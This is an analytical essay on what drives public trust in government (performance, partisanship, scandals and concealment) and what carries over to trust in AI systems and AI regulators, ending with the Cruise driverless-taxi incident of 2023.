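*A Meta-Analysis of the Government Performance—Trust Link* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2021), the largest summary of this research, combined the results of 72 studies. It found a link between performance and trust whether researchers used people's own ratings of performance or objective data, and whether they studied a whole government or a single agency. The link in the objective data suggests that the correlation doesn't come only from trusting people giving generous ratings.

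The link was stronger for local government, in countries where people are less ready to accept unequal power, and when researchers measured a government's outputs, meaning the services it delivers. All of this roughly fits the chain, since people can see their local services more easily than the effects of national policy. But a meta-analysis shares the weaknesses of the studies in it, and a correlation across 72 studies doesn't establish that better performance causes higher trust.

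Trust in government is also associated with economic results. *A Note on Factors Influencing Trust in Government* (Boskin, Kleiner and Whiton, 2025) uses surveys from 34 OECD countries between 2007 and 2023 to estimate that trust rises with income per person, income growth and social spending, and falls with inflation, unemployment and government debt. The estimates give inflation more weight relative to unemployment than the "misery index", which adds the two rates together. That seems plausible, because everyone pays higher prices, while most people keep their jobs when unemployment rises. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 52% of people named inflation among their country's three most important problems, and 23% named unemployment.

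Trust that rises and falls with the economy reflects government performance only to the extent that the government controls the economy. If a war elsewhere raises energy prices, trust falls even though the government is as competent as before. The public is then responding partly to results the government didn't control.

### Everyday services and complex decisions

The OECD's survey asks people how well governments do 27 things and about their trust in several institutions, so it can show which opinions of performance go with trust in each institution. The OECD (2026) compared people in the same country who differed in one opinion but had similar other opinions and backgrounds. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a person is to trust each institution if her opinion on one point is one standard deviation more favourable. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance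 between one person's answer and the national average.

| More favourable opinion of | National government | Civil service | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative services | +1.9 | +5.6 | +4.0 |
| Agencies' use of personal data | +1.5 | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| Government's use of evidence in its decisions | +6.0 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Government's support for people in an economic crisis | +3.1 | No clear link | No clear link |

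Satisfaction with everyday services is about three times as strongly associated with trust in the civil service as with trust in the national government. Even if the association with trust in the national government were entirely causal, a very large improvement in satisfaction would raise that trust by only about two points. People seem to credit the institution they deal with directly.

Trends over time fit this pattern. In countries that took part in all three waves of the survey, satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 65% in 2023 and 67% in 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that trust in the national government fell from 43.2% to 40.8% over the first two waves, then rose to 42.7%, slightly below its 2021 level.

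The OECD's figures suggest that a national government should concentrate on its big decisions instead, but there is reason to doubt this. A passport applicant knows how long she waited, but she can hardly know whether ministers used the best available evidence when they reformed pensions, and the reform may take decades to show results. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) notes that uncertainty, long time horizons and conflicting interests make such decisions especially open to scepticism. When people cannot observe performance, they probably judge it by whether they trust the government in general. People who say that ministers use good evidence may then mean little more than that they trust those ministers, which would produce a strong correlation even if performance had no effect on trust.

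The same doubt applies to the OECD's analysis of change. The OECD took the countries where trust in the national government moved by at least four points between 2023 and 2025, and calculated how much of that movement could be expected from changes in people's opinions of how the government works. The share was at least 40% in all of these countries except Norway and Spain, and opinions of complex decisions accounted for far more of it than opinions of everyday services. But a popular new prime minister could improve those opinions and raise trust at the same time, before the new government had achieved anything. The OECD warns in its *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* that its results do not establish causes and that trust and perceptions probably affect each other.

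### The Great Recession

Cases where performance changed for reasons that had little to do with trust give better evidence of whether performance affects trust. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly also help, because they show which attitude changed first. They suggest that people who are dissatisfied with welfare services come to distrust politicians, and that this distrust then makes them more pessimistic about the services. The effect on trust seems clearer for social services than for economic insecurity.

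Lee used the recession that began around 2008 as a natural experiment. The recession raised unemployment and forced cuts in public services, and it hit some countries much harder than others. Lee compared trust before the recession and in 2012 in four hard-hit countries and four less affected ones, using a European survey that measures trust in parliament, the courts, the police, politicians and parties on a scale from 0 to 10. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less affected countries from the change in the hard-hit ones, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all eight equally.

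| Country | Change in unemployment rate, 2006–2012 (points) | Trust before | Trust in 2012 | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +15.4 | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |
| Italy | +3.9 | 4.50 | 3.55 | −0.95 |
| Spain | +16.3 | 4.61 | 4.07 | −0.53 |
| Portugal | +7.9 | 3.64 | 3.12 | −0.52 |
| Belgium | −0.7 | 4.91 | 4.62 | −0.29 |
| France | +0.9 | 4.29 | 4.20 | −0.10 |
| Germany | −4.9 | 4.51 | 4.62 | +0.11 |
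| Netherlands | +1.9 | 5.46 | 5.60 | +0.15 |

With every country weighted equally, trust fell by an average of 1.01 points in the hard-hit group and 0.03 in the other, so the recession appears to have reduced trust by about one point out of ten. Every hard-hit country lost more trust than any country in the other group, which is good evidence that very bad results reduce trust.

The size of the effect is much less certain. About half of the hard-hit group's fall comes from Greece, where Lee had no survey from 2006 and used one from 2004 instead. According to the OECD, a different survey shows that Greek trust in government peaked in 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics, and then dropped steeply, so some of the Greek decline probably happened before the recession. Without Greece, the estimate falls from about one point to 0.64. Lee also compared Greece with the Netherlands and found a far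 larger effect, but that figure is bound to be too high because Lee chose those two countries for having the biggest fall and the biggest rise.

Trust also did not fall in proportion to unemployment. Unemployment rose about four times as much in Spain as in Italy, yet Italians lost almost twice as much trust. Lee acknowledges that political unrest may have contributed and that the recession affected the comparison countries too. Trust fell more among people on low incomes, who suffered most from job losses and service cuts. This suggests that people were reacting to results they had felt themselves. But Lee also mentions public anger that governments had rescued banks at ordinary taxpayers' expense, which is a complaint about fairness.

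Greece's economy has recovered since then, but trust in its government has not. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the economy has grown faster than the euro area average. Yet the share of Greeks with high or moderately high trust in their government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. The OECD suggests that public perceptions may lag behind improvements. A lag could explain why trust rises late, but it does not explain well why trust would fall during a recovery. Either Greeks were judging their government on something other than the economy, or the improvement had not reached many of them.

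### Experiments and a natural disaster

In *Government Performance and Democracy*, Becher, Longuet-Marx and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether information about results changes opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they surveyed 22,500 people in 12 countries and gave randomly chosen groups different short texts. The texts told people how badly the pandemic had hit their country's health or economy compared with other countries, and some also praised or blamed the government. Because the texts were assigned at random, earlier distrust and other traits of the readers could not explain a difference between the groups.

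People used both kinds of information, and gave health and the economy about equal weight. The researchers then isolated the change in satisfaction with the government that the texts caused, and tested whether it affected people's opinion of democracy. A one-point drop in satisfaction with the head of government lowered satisfaction with how democracy works by about half a point, but did not raise support for undemocratic government.

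The experiment measured satisfaction, the step before trust. It also gave people the information, so it didn't test whether they would notice results for themselves. The estimates apply only to people whose opinions such texts can change. Within those limits, the experiment is the clearest evidence here that news of results changes how people judge a government.

A large body of similar work supports it. Meng and Li (2025), in *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, combined 461 results from 75 studies of how people respond to information about public bodies' performance. On average, the information improved their attitudes and their perceptions of performance. The effects tended to be stronger when the information came from a third party, when it was positive, and when it gave absolute figures, such as "85% on time" for the passport office rather than "better than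 most offices". People may discount an agency's praise of itself, which would explain the stronger effect of third parties. The average improvement doesn't show that the added trust was warranted, because positive information could raise trust whether or not it was true. To show that, a study would have to compare accurate reports about good and bad agencies and find that trust rose more for the good ones.

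Researchers had survey data from before and after the magnitude 7.1 earthquake that struck Mexico City in September 2017. *Disaster and political trust* reports that general political trust fell by 11%, and that living near relief efforts may have offset the fall. The fall alone is weak evidence about performance, because governments don't cause earthquakes, although people may have blamed officials for weak buildings or slow rescues. The finding about relief is more relevant, since it suggests that people who could see the state helping kept more of their trust. But relief workers don't choose locations at random, and the neighbourhoods they went to may have differed in other ways.

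### A school reform that lost votes

Better results can even reduce support for a government. In an experiment in Liberia, a large school reform improved schools in many respects but reduced the governing party's share of the presidential vote by 2.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of its vote. Sandholtz (2025), in *The Politics of Public Service Reform*, attributes much of this loss to teachers. The reform made them less satisfied with their jobs, less supportive of the government and less active in politics, and the party lost the most votes where teachers' political activity fell the most.

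People's votes don't always reflect how much they trust the government. A parent may trust the government more because her child's school has improved but still vote for another party because of taxes, and another voter may support a party she distrusts because she fears the alternative. If teachers had been encouraging their neighbours to vote for the governing party and then stopped, the party could lose votes even if the neighbours' opinion of it stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better schools reduced trust, but it does show that a reform affects a service's providers as well as its users, and that the providers' reaction can outweigh the users' gratitude.

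### Whose trust follows results

If people have to learn about a government's performance before they can respond to it, trust should follow performance more closely where information flows freely. Norris tested this in *Trust in Government Redux* (2022) by comparing average trust in political institutions with expert ratings of how well each of 78 countries is governed. She called a country open if it scored above average for freedom of expression and access to alternative sources of information, and closed if it scored below. The table shows the correlation between trust and the ratings, where 1 would mean that trust rises perfectly in step with the rating, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that trust falls perfectly in step as the rating rises.

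| Expert rating | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Rule of law | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

Among open societies, differences in the control of corruption statistically account for about a third of the variation in trust between countries. Among closed societies, they account for none, and the least democratic governments are the most trusted.

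People in closed societies seem to want the same things from their governments as people elsewhere. In ten closed societies, including Vietnam, Iran and Kenya, Norris found that people trusted the government more if they thought it was competent, wanted to serve the country and was free of corruption. Perceived competence had the strongest link with trust. Trust is therefore still linked to perceived results, but those perceptions do not reliably match the actual results. State propaganda could explain the mismatch. So could fear, because people who suspect that the authorities will see their answers may claim to trust a government they despise. Norris thinks both probably play a part.

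The comparison has weaknesses. "Closed" covers a wide range, from China to Brazil and Mexico, and rich countries may have both better government and more trusting people for long-standing reasons. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. *Perceptions of Productivity and Performance in Europe and The United States* (2007) warned that the subjectivity of such government-wide indicators can lead to mistaken comparisons between countries.

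Norris expected education to strengthen the connection too, by helping people interpret what they learn. Among the 31 open societies with more educated populations, the correlation between trust and control of corruption was 0.77. Several correlations were strongly negative among the nine less educated ones, but nine countries are too few to support a conclusion. Boskin and colleagues found that higher levels of education and skill go with lower trust across OECD countries. The two results are compatible, because a well-educated public could trust governments less on average and still be better at telling good ones from bad (its trust would have high resolution, in the terms used for AI systems).

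### What carries over to AI

The evidence supports a limited link between performance and trust. Very bad results reduce trust, news of results changes opinions, and good everyday service earns trust mainly for the institution that provides it. If AI follows the same pattern, a bank chatbot that solves customers' problems will increase their trust in that chatbot, and perhaps in the bank, but will do little for their trust in AI companies or in AI as a whole.

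Expectations probably matter at least as much for AI as for government, since developers advertise each new model as a great advance. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its publicity leads users to expect 1%. Users who had expected 10% from the old version may be less satisfied with the new one. A developer that wants trust to follow reliability therefore has a reason to publish the actual error rate.

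Norris's results raise a more serious problem. If only the hospital and the manufacturer know how many tumours an AI scan reader misses, patients are in much the same position as citizens who hear about their government only from state television. They may value accuracy as much as anyone, but they can't base their trust on it. The comparison fits chatbots less well, because users can check many of a chatbot's answers and outsiders can test it without the company's permission.

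Some differences between government and AI should make the link between performance and trust stronger for AI. A tester can count how often a translation system gets a sentence wrong, whereas a government can claim credit for a boom it did not cause. People who dislike a chatbot can also try a rival the same afternoon and compare the two, while voters usually have to wait for an election to change their government. Other differences should weaken the link. Most people feel a recession, but a tumour missed by an AI system may come to light months later and affect one family. A user's experience with a model also goes out of date whenever the developer replaces it.

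The greatest difference between studying trust in government and studying trust in AI is that researchers can vary an AI system's accuracy in an experiment, as Jacovi and Miller propose. They cannot randomly assign citizens to a competent or an incompetent government and then measure their trust.

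## How to separate trust from party loyalty

Elections give researchers something close to an experiment on trust in government. New leaders take over on a known date, while most of the institutions under them keep the same staff, rules and record. If trust in one of those institutions then rises among one party's supporters and falls among the other's, a change in performance can't explain the split, because both groups see the same performance.

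Take a passport office that delivers 85% of passports on time both before and after an election. Suppose trust in it rises from 40% to 60% among the winning party's supporters and falls from 60% to 36% among the losing party's. These changes have two parts:

- Shared change = the average of the two parties' changes
- Partisan change = half the difference between the two parties' changes

In this case, the shared change is −2 points and the partisan change is 22 points. If the parties are the same size, total trust falls from 50% to 48%, so anyone who looked only at the total would see little change.

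The test works only if the institution's record stayed the same. The two groups should also contain the same people throughout, since someone who comes to like a new president may start calling herself a supporter of the president's party. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly avoid that problem.

### Two kinds of change in American trust

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the answers by party. Each row below uses a single pollster, because pollsters can differ widely even in the same month. In October 2008, one found that 12% of Democrats trusted the government and another found 34%.

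| Period | Democrats | Republicans | Shared change | Partisan change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2001 (September 11 attacks) | 26% → 47% | 38% → 70% | +26.5 | 5.5 |
| January 2006 to October 2008 (Iraq war, financial crisis) | 23% → 12% | 51% → 19% | −21.5 | 10.5 |
| August 2020 to April 2021 (Trump to Biden) | 12% → 36% | 28% → 9% | +2.5 | 21.5 |
| May 2024 to February 2025 (Biden to Trump) | 35% → 15% | 11% → 20% | −5.5 | 14.5 |

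Trust moved in the same direction in both parties after the attacks and the crisis, but in opposite directions after the two changes of president. Republican trust may have risen more in 2001 because George W. Bush also took over from Bill Clinton that January. The February 2025 survey ended less than three weeks after the inauguration. By then, Democratic trust had fallen by 20 of the 26 points it would lose by September. The new government had not had time to achieve much, though people had had time to hear its plans.

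Independents are a useful comparison because they see the same government but belong to neither party. According to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025), trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points among Republicans in the year after September 2024 and fell by more than 50 points among Democrats. Independents' trust hardly changed, which suggests that performance had little to do with either swing.

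The partisan trust gap has grown mainly because fewer people trust governments run by the other party. In Gallup's surveys, about 70% of the president's supporters trust the government to handle domestic problems, the same as in the 1970s. Among the president's opponents, the share has fallen from 54% to 18%. *Origin of (A)symmetry* (Teeselink and Melios, 2025) also found a steady increase since 1974 in how much trust depends on which party holds the presidency.

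A change of president can even move the national average without any change in performance. Morisi, Jost and Singh studied two American survey series covering five decades. According to a summary published by LSE (2019), conservatives' confidence in government in one series was 16 points higher under a president who shared their ideology, while liberals' was only 10 points higher. If the two groups are equally large, average confidence is 3 points higher under a conservative president because conservatives react more. This difference may be disappearing, since Bell found that the parties' latest two swings were nearly equal in size and opposite in direction.

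### Why trust switches

Luke Keele argued in 2005 that people's trust in government depends on whether their own party is in power. Hetherington and Rudolph, in *Why Washington Won’t Work*, attribute this mainly to Americans' growing dislike of the other party. In an interview with Sides (2015), they said that people don't trust what they hate, and that Republicans felt more warmly about atheists than about the Democratic Party.

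They also found that supporters of the two parties see different results. In 2012, most Democrats thought the economy was improving and most Republicans thought it was getting worse, although they lived in roughly the same economy. Trust still followed performance, but only as each party's supporters saw it. Trust also depends on what is in the news. Americans trust the parts of government that protect them from foreign threats more than the parts that deal with domestic problems. When attention moved from terrorism to the failing economy in Bush's second term, Republicans lost trust in a government run by their own party.

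That last case shows that very bad results can overcome party loyalty, but good results seem less able to. When Hetherington and Rudolph told people about things the government had done well, trust rose slightly among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. The pandemic experiment by Becher and colleagues was more encouraging, but it measured satisfaction, which may be easier to change than trust.

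Some people may not mean what they tell pollsters. A Republican might call the economy strong just to show support for a Republican president. Democrats and Republicans swapped views of the economy between November 2024 and April 2025, and PsyPost reports research that found this kind of show of support did not explain the change. If the same is true of questions about trust, most of the partisan switch in those answers is sincere.

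### Institutions that are meant to be neutral

People outside the United States also trust a government more if they voted for it. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 54% of people who had voted for a governing party trusted the national government, compared with 28% of those who had not. The gap ranged from 7 points in Lithuania to 39 in Italy.

Government supporters unsurprisingly trust the government more than everyone else does. The OECD found that they also trust the civil service more, by 15 points, and the police, by 12, even though both are supposed to serve everyone alike. In 17 countries with comparable data, the civil service gap grew from 10 points in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 15 in 2025. Supporters' trust in the civil service stayed about the same, while everyone else's fell from 47% to 42%. Worse service probably doesn't explain the fall, because satisfaction with administrative services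 rose slightly over those years.

These figures are weaker evidence than the American swings. People whom the state serves well may be more likely to vote for the party in power, so the government's performance could produce part of the gap. Some of the countries also changed governments between surveys, which moved people from one group to the other.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a closer match for an independent AI safety body. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025) found in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* that from 2001 to 2023 trust in the bank was always highest among supporters of the president's party, even though it is partly insulated from politics. This pattern did not hold around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, when Republicans still trusted the bank less than Democrats did. Republicans already expected much lower inflation than Democrats, so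 they had not simply been slow to react to the election. Binder and colleagues suggest that the high inflation that began in 2021 may have done lasting damage to Republicans' trust in the bank, or that Republicans have become more sceptical of government by experts, whoever is president.

### The test applied to AI

Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys on AI came before and after a change of president. The table shows Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share of people with little or no confidence, so a rise means less trust.

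| Little or no confidence in | Democrats | Republicans | Shared change | Partisan change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | +5.5 | 14.5 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | −0.5 | 6.5 |

Most of the change on regulation was partisan. This partisan change was the same size as the one in trust in government as a whole when Trump returned to office. The exact match is a coincidence, but the similarity suggests that many people answered the question about AI based on their general view of the government. On companies, the parties had almost the same view in 2024 and were 12 points apart two years later, although the total did not change.

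The gap seems to be partly about who is in charge of AI and partly about AI itself. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports in its headline that the parties' views on regulation differ. More recent polls also show differences over the technology. YouGov found in February 2026 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. In an AP-NORC poll described by the Associated Press, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

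Still, AI is much less partisan than the presidency. In the same AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a September poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% Democrats. Both parties' positions kept shifting, so a voter who wanted to adopt her party's position would have trouble finding out what it was.

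Party loyalty alone does not explain one of Gallup's results. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop in any political group. The same president was in office for both surveys and strongly supported the industry, so party loyalty should have kept Republican trust steady or raised it. Trust fell even more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Young people are increasingly worried about jobs, which may explain more of their loss of trust than party does.

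### When party is evidence

Some of the switch in confidence about regulation may be reasonable. Who runs a regulator affects what it will do, so an election result is evidence about future regulation. The Washington Times (2026) describes the new administration as focused on deregulation and as having reversed earlier federal oversight of AI. A Democrat who wants strict testing of AI systems therefore had good reason to lose confidence, while a Republican who thinks strict rules would let China take the lead had reason to gain some. Both were responding to the same change, but they disagree about what effective regulation is.

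In that case the regulator's record did not stay the same, so the test cannot separate loyalty from judgement. The argument is weaker for companies. Lighter oversight may lead companies to take less care, which could justify the Democrats' loss of confidence, but it is harder to see why it would lead Republicans to see companies as more responsible. The argument is weaker still for the police, who in the United States mostly answer to cities and counties. Deseret News (2025) reports that Democrats' confidence in the police fell by 16 points in the year the presidency changed hands.

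An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose researchers describe a body that tests AI models before release, and tell half of the participants that a Democratic administration runs it and the other half that a Republican one does. Suppose 60% of Democrats trust it in the first case and 30% in the second. The researchers then repeat the experiment with new participants, who also learn that the body tests every model, publishes the results and blocked two releases last year. If the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, participants were mostly using party to guess what the body would do. If it stays near 30, most of it is loyalty. The researchers should also ask what participants expect the body to do next year, because some may doubt that it will stay strict under the other party.

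Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to survey the same people several times and check whether their answers changed after the regulator's decisions. The most informative case would be an administration that did the opposite of what its party had led people to expect. If a Republican administration introduced strict testing and Democrats who had asked for it trusted the regulator no more than before, their distrust would not be about regulation. Surveys two years apart, like Pew's, are too infrequent to show this.

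### Reporting trust by party

Anyone who tracks trust in an AI system or a safety body should report it separately for each party and for independents, and compare changes in reliability with the changes in trust that all these groups share. Independents' answers also need care, because a fall in distrust doesn't necessarily mean a rise in trust. Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low* (2025) reports that the share of independents who distrusted the federal government fell from 67% to 48% in a year, while the share who said they didn't know or couldn't answer rose from 1% to 16%.

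Survey questions should also name a specific institution. Hetherington and Rudolph found that people trusted particular agencies, even politically contested ones such as the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington". Feelings about the president will probably affect answers about "the government" and AI more than answers about a named testing institute.

A company can also use survey results broken down by party to see whether the public has begun to identify it with one side. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Public anger at the industry's closeness to the president is a more likely cause than a change in OpenAI's products, since it is hard to see how those could have become better for Republicans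 and worse for Democrats. In a poll described in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49% of voters thought Trump's AI policies served a pro-Big Tech agenda, though an advocacy group helped to run that poll.

Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only 1 point. People in both parties may have judged it on its conduct. It could also be that fewer people had a settled view of it, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of Americans used its chatbot, Claude, and 44% used ChatGPT.

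A partisan reputation can make an AI system less useful even if the system stays the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was less persuasive in conversations about people's misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Such a reputation may also be hard to lose. Binder and colleagues told some participants how the Federal Reserve's leaders are appointed and how independent the bank is, but this did little to narrow the gap between the parties. An AI safety body that comes to look partisan will probably need to do more than explain that it is independent.

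## How failures and scandals move trust, and how to report them

Slovic (1993) claimed in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that bad news lowers trust more than equally strong good news raises it (the asymmetry principle). If he is right, an AI company could spend years earning trust with reliable systems and then lose it through one failure, even if that failure hardly changes how reliable the systems are.

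### Does bad news count for more?

Slovic's evidence came from a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant. He later published the data as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Participants read 45 possible news items about the plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers if it were the only news they had. Bad items had much larger effects than good ones. The good item with the strongest effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

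The method relies on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly. It is also hard to tell whether a good item and a bad item are equally strong evidence. For example, falsified safety records are strong evidence of bad management, but a year without an accident is only weak evidence of good management, because badly run plants usually get through a year without one too.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tested another explanation, that bad news may have more effect because it fits people's existing opinions. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most British people opposed. Bad news again had more effect than good news, and the results largely supported the explanation. People with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events in line with those views, though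 bad news still counted for more among people with intermediate views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, also found evidence that both the type of news and people's initial trust matter.

Many Americans are in the middle on AI, including the 37% who chose the middle option in Pew's survey. If they resemble the undecided people in Britain, bad news about AI will affect them more than good news.

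### How much trust a scandal costs

Real scandals are better evidence than imagined news. On 31 January 2013, the newspaper *El País* published documents by Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of Spain's governing party. They indicated that the party had taken illegal donations and paid cash bonuses to its leaders. Interviewers for the European Social Survey had started work in Spain eight days earlier. Nobody had chosen the interview dates with the leak in mind, so people interviewed before and after it should have been alike in most other ways.

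The 230 people who answered before the leak gave politicians an average trust score of 2.3 out of 10, and the 1,198 who answered in the following four weeks gave them 1.8. After adjusting for age, employment, region and a few other differences, the gap is 0.45 points, larger than the gap between people who had voted for the governing party and people who had not. The leak's effect on the governing party's voters was not clearly different from its effect on other people.

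The effect faded within months. It was 0.50 points in the first week, but 0.32 points and no longer statistically significant across everyone who answered up to 12 May. The second figure includes the February interviews, so the effect in April and May was probably even smaller.

Local scandals may do more lasting damage. *Trust no more* links corruption scandals in Spanish local government between 1999 and 2009 to a 2009 survey of trust in local politicians. The scandals lowered trust and made people see their politicians as more corrupt. Perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their earlier level, but the loss of trust lasted longer. So people can remain unwilling to depend on an institution even after they stop thinking it is unusually corrupt.

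*The Aftermath of Political Scandals* (von Sikorski, 2018), the broadest summary, reviewed 78 studies with more than 54,000 participants. Scandals generally lowered people's opinion of the politicians involved. Most of the studies did not report enough to calculate a common effect size, and 69% used student samples, so the review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

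Costas-Pérez and colleagues found that corruption cases in Spain had no effect on votes when they received little coverage or led to no further action in the courts. Politicians could lose up to 14% of the vote when cases brought heavy coverage and criminal charges. Hypocrisy also made scandals more damaging, as when a politician who had campaigned on moral values admitted an affair. AI companies that advertise their concern for safety may likewise lose more trust when their systems cause harm.

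A scandal can do the most damage among the people who trusted most beforehand. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) questioned 559 Austrians before and just after a major scandal broke late in the 2017 election campaign. The scandal was particularly damaging among supporters of the candidate involved, and those who knew a lot about it also lost trust in other politicians. Something similar may happen in AI, where a failure at one company could reduce trust in its competitors, even if their systems are more reliable.

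### When good news has the larger effect

Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Political probity increases trust in government*, found the opposite of Slovic's asymmetry. In 2014 they randomly assigned Americans to read one of three articles. Two looked like *New York Times* opinion pieces by a former corruption prosecutor. One argued that political corruption was rampant, and the other that it only seemed rampant and that most officials were honest. The third, used for comparison, was about two celebrities.

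The article on honesty raised trust in government by 0.33 standard deviations among 643 online workers and by 0.21 among 1,324 people chosen to resemble the population. The second figure is probably the better estimate. The article on corruption changed trust by −0.03 and −0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. In a third experiment, similar articles about honesty and corruption in American football had no clear effect on trust in government, so the effect of the honesty article was not just a general response to pleasant news.

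Martin and colleagues consider two explanations for the difference. One is that trust was already so low that the survey could not record a further fall. In the comparison group, over 80% gave negative answers to all four questions on a trust scale, and about 30% gave the lowest possible answers. But a statistical method that allows for this limit produced similar results, which counts against the limit as the main explanation.

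The other explanation is that people change their minds more when evidence differs from what they expected. Most participants already thought politicians were corrupt, so an article saying so gave them little reason to change their trust. They found that article more persuasive than the one on honesty, yet readers of the honesty article were much more likely to say that it had changed their views. This is also a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how news would affect their trust. Someone who thinks managers are liars may say that another lie would greatly lower her trust, even though she has hardly any left.

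A single way of reasoning can produce both patterns. Suppose a piece of good news about a company is ten times more likely if the company is honest, and a piece of bad news is ten times more likely if it is dishonest. By Bayes' rule, the good news multiplies the odds that the company is honest by ten and the bad news divides them by ten, so the two are equally strong evidence.

| Belief that the company is honest | After the good news | After the bad news |
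|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.5% (+4.5 points) | 65.5% (−29.5) |
| 50% | 91% (+41) | 9% (−41) |
| 5% | 34.5% (+29.5) | 0.5% (−4.5) |

People who start with high trust react as Slovic predicted, and people who start with low trust do the reverse, even though nobody in the table is biased. The calculation does not explain why bad news had more effect on the undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey. Those people may have been biased towards bad news, or the bad items may have been stronger evidence than the good ones.

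None of this makes the added trust in Martin and colleagues' experiment warranted. American officials were no more honest after people read the article than before. The researchers also did not follow up with the participants, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

### Why counting failures misleads

Even people who weigh each piece of news correctly will misjudge a system if they hear only about its failures. Suppose fleet A of self-driving cars has driven 100 million miles with 100 crashes, and fleet B has driven 1 million miles with 5. If newspapers run one story about each crash, A gets 20 times as many stories as B. But A has had 1 crash per million miles and B has had 5, so anyone who judges by the number of stories will choose the more dangerous fleet.

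B's record is short, so its true crash rate is uncertain. B had 5 crashes in a million miles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.7 crashes per million miles. A's interval is about 0.8 to 1.2. The intervals do not overlap, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

One more crash should hardly lower trust in A, because it raises the estimated rate from 1 to 1.01 per million miles, an increase of 1%. If A drives a million miles a week, we should already expect about one crash a week. For B, one more crash raises the estimate from 5 to 6, an increase of 20%. A single failure should therefore change trust much more when a system is new.

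Some crashes justify a larger loss of trust even in A. All the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so if a software fault makes one misjudge a junction, the rest would probably do the same. A human driver's mistake doesn't make other people drive worse. If the fault is new, perhaps because of a recent update, the first 100 million miles are a poor guide to the next million. Severity matters too, and a crash rate doesn't distinguish minor crashes from fatal ones.

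### What concealment does to a record

The calculation for fleet A assumes that its owner reported every crash. Suppose people are 95% sure that the owner's record is honest, and then learn that it concealed part of what happened in a crash. An honest company might leave something out by accident, but if a dishonest one is ten times as likely to do so, their confidence in the record's honesty should fall to about 66%, as in the first row of the table above.

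Lower belief in the owner's honesty casts doubt on its record for all 100 million miles. Suppose a dishonest owner that reports 1 crash per million miles really has 5. Before the concealment was known, people should have expected 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 crashes per million miles. Afterwards they should expect 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 5, or about 2.4. The concealment roughly doubles the expected crash rate, whereas an honest report of one more crash would have raised it by about 1%. If the owner later conceals something else in the same way, belief in its honesty should fall to about 16%.

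On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early account to reporters left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

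The crash alone justified some loss of trust, because it exposed a fault in software that the whole fleet shared, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix it. The omission also gave regulators reason to doubt Cruise's other reports, including those about crashes in which its cars were not at fault.

How much doubt was reasonable depends on why Cruise left out the dragging. Lawyers hired by the company reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead. If they are right, an honest but badly run company might well have done the same. If a dishonest company was only three times as likely to do it, belief in Cruise's honesty should fall from 95% to 86%.

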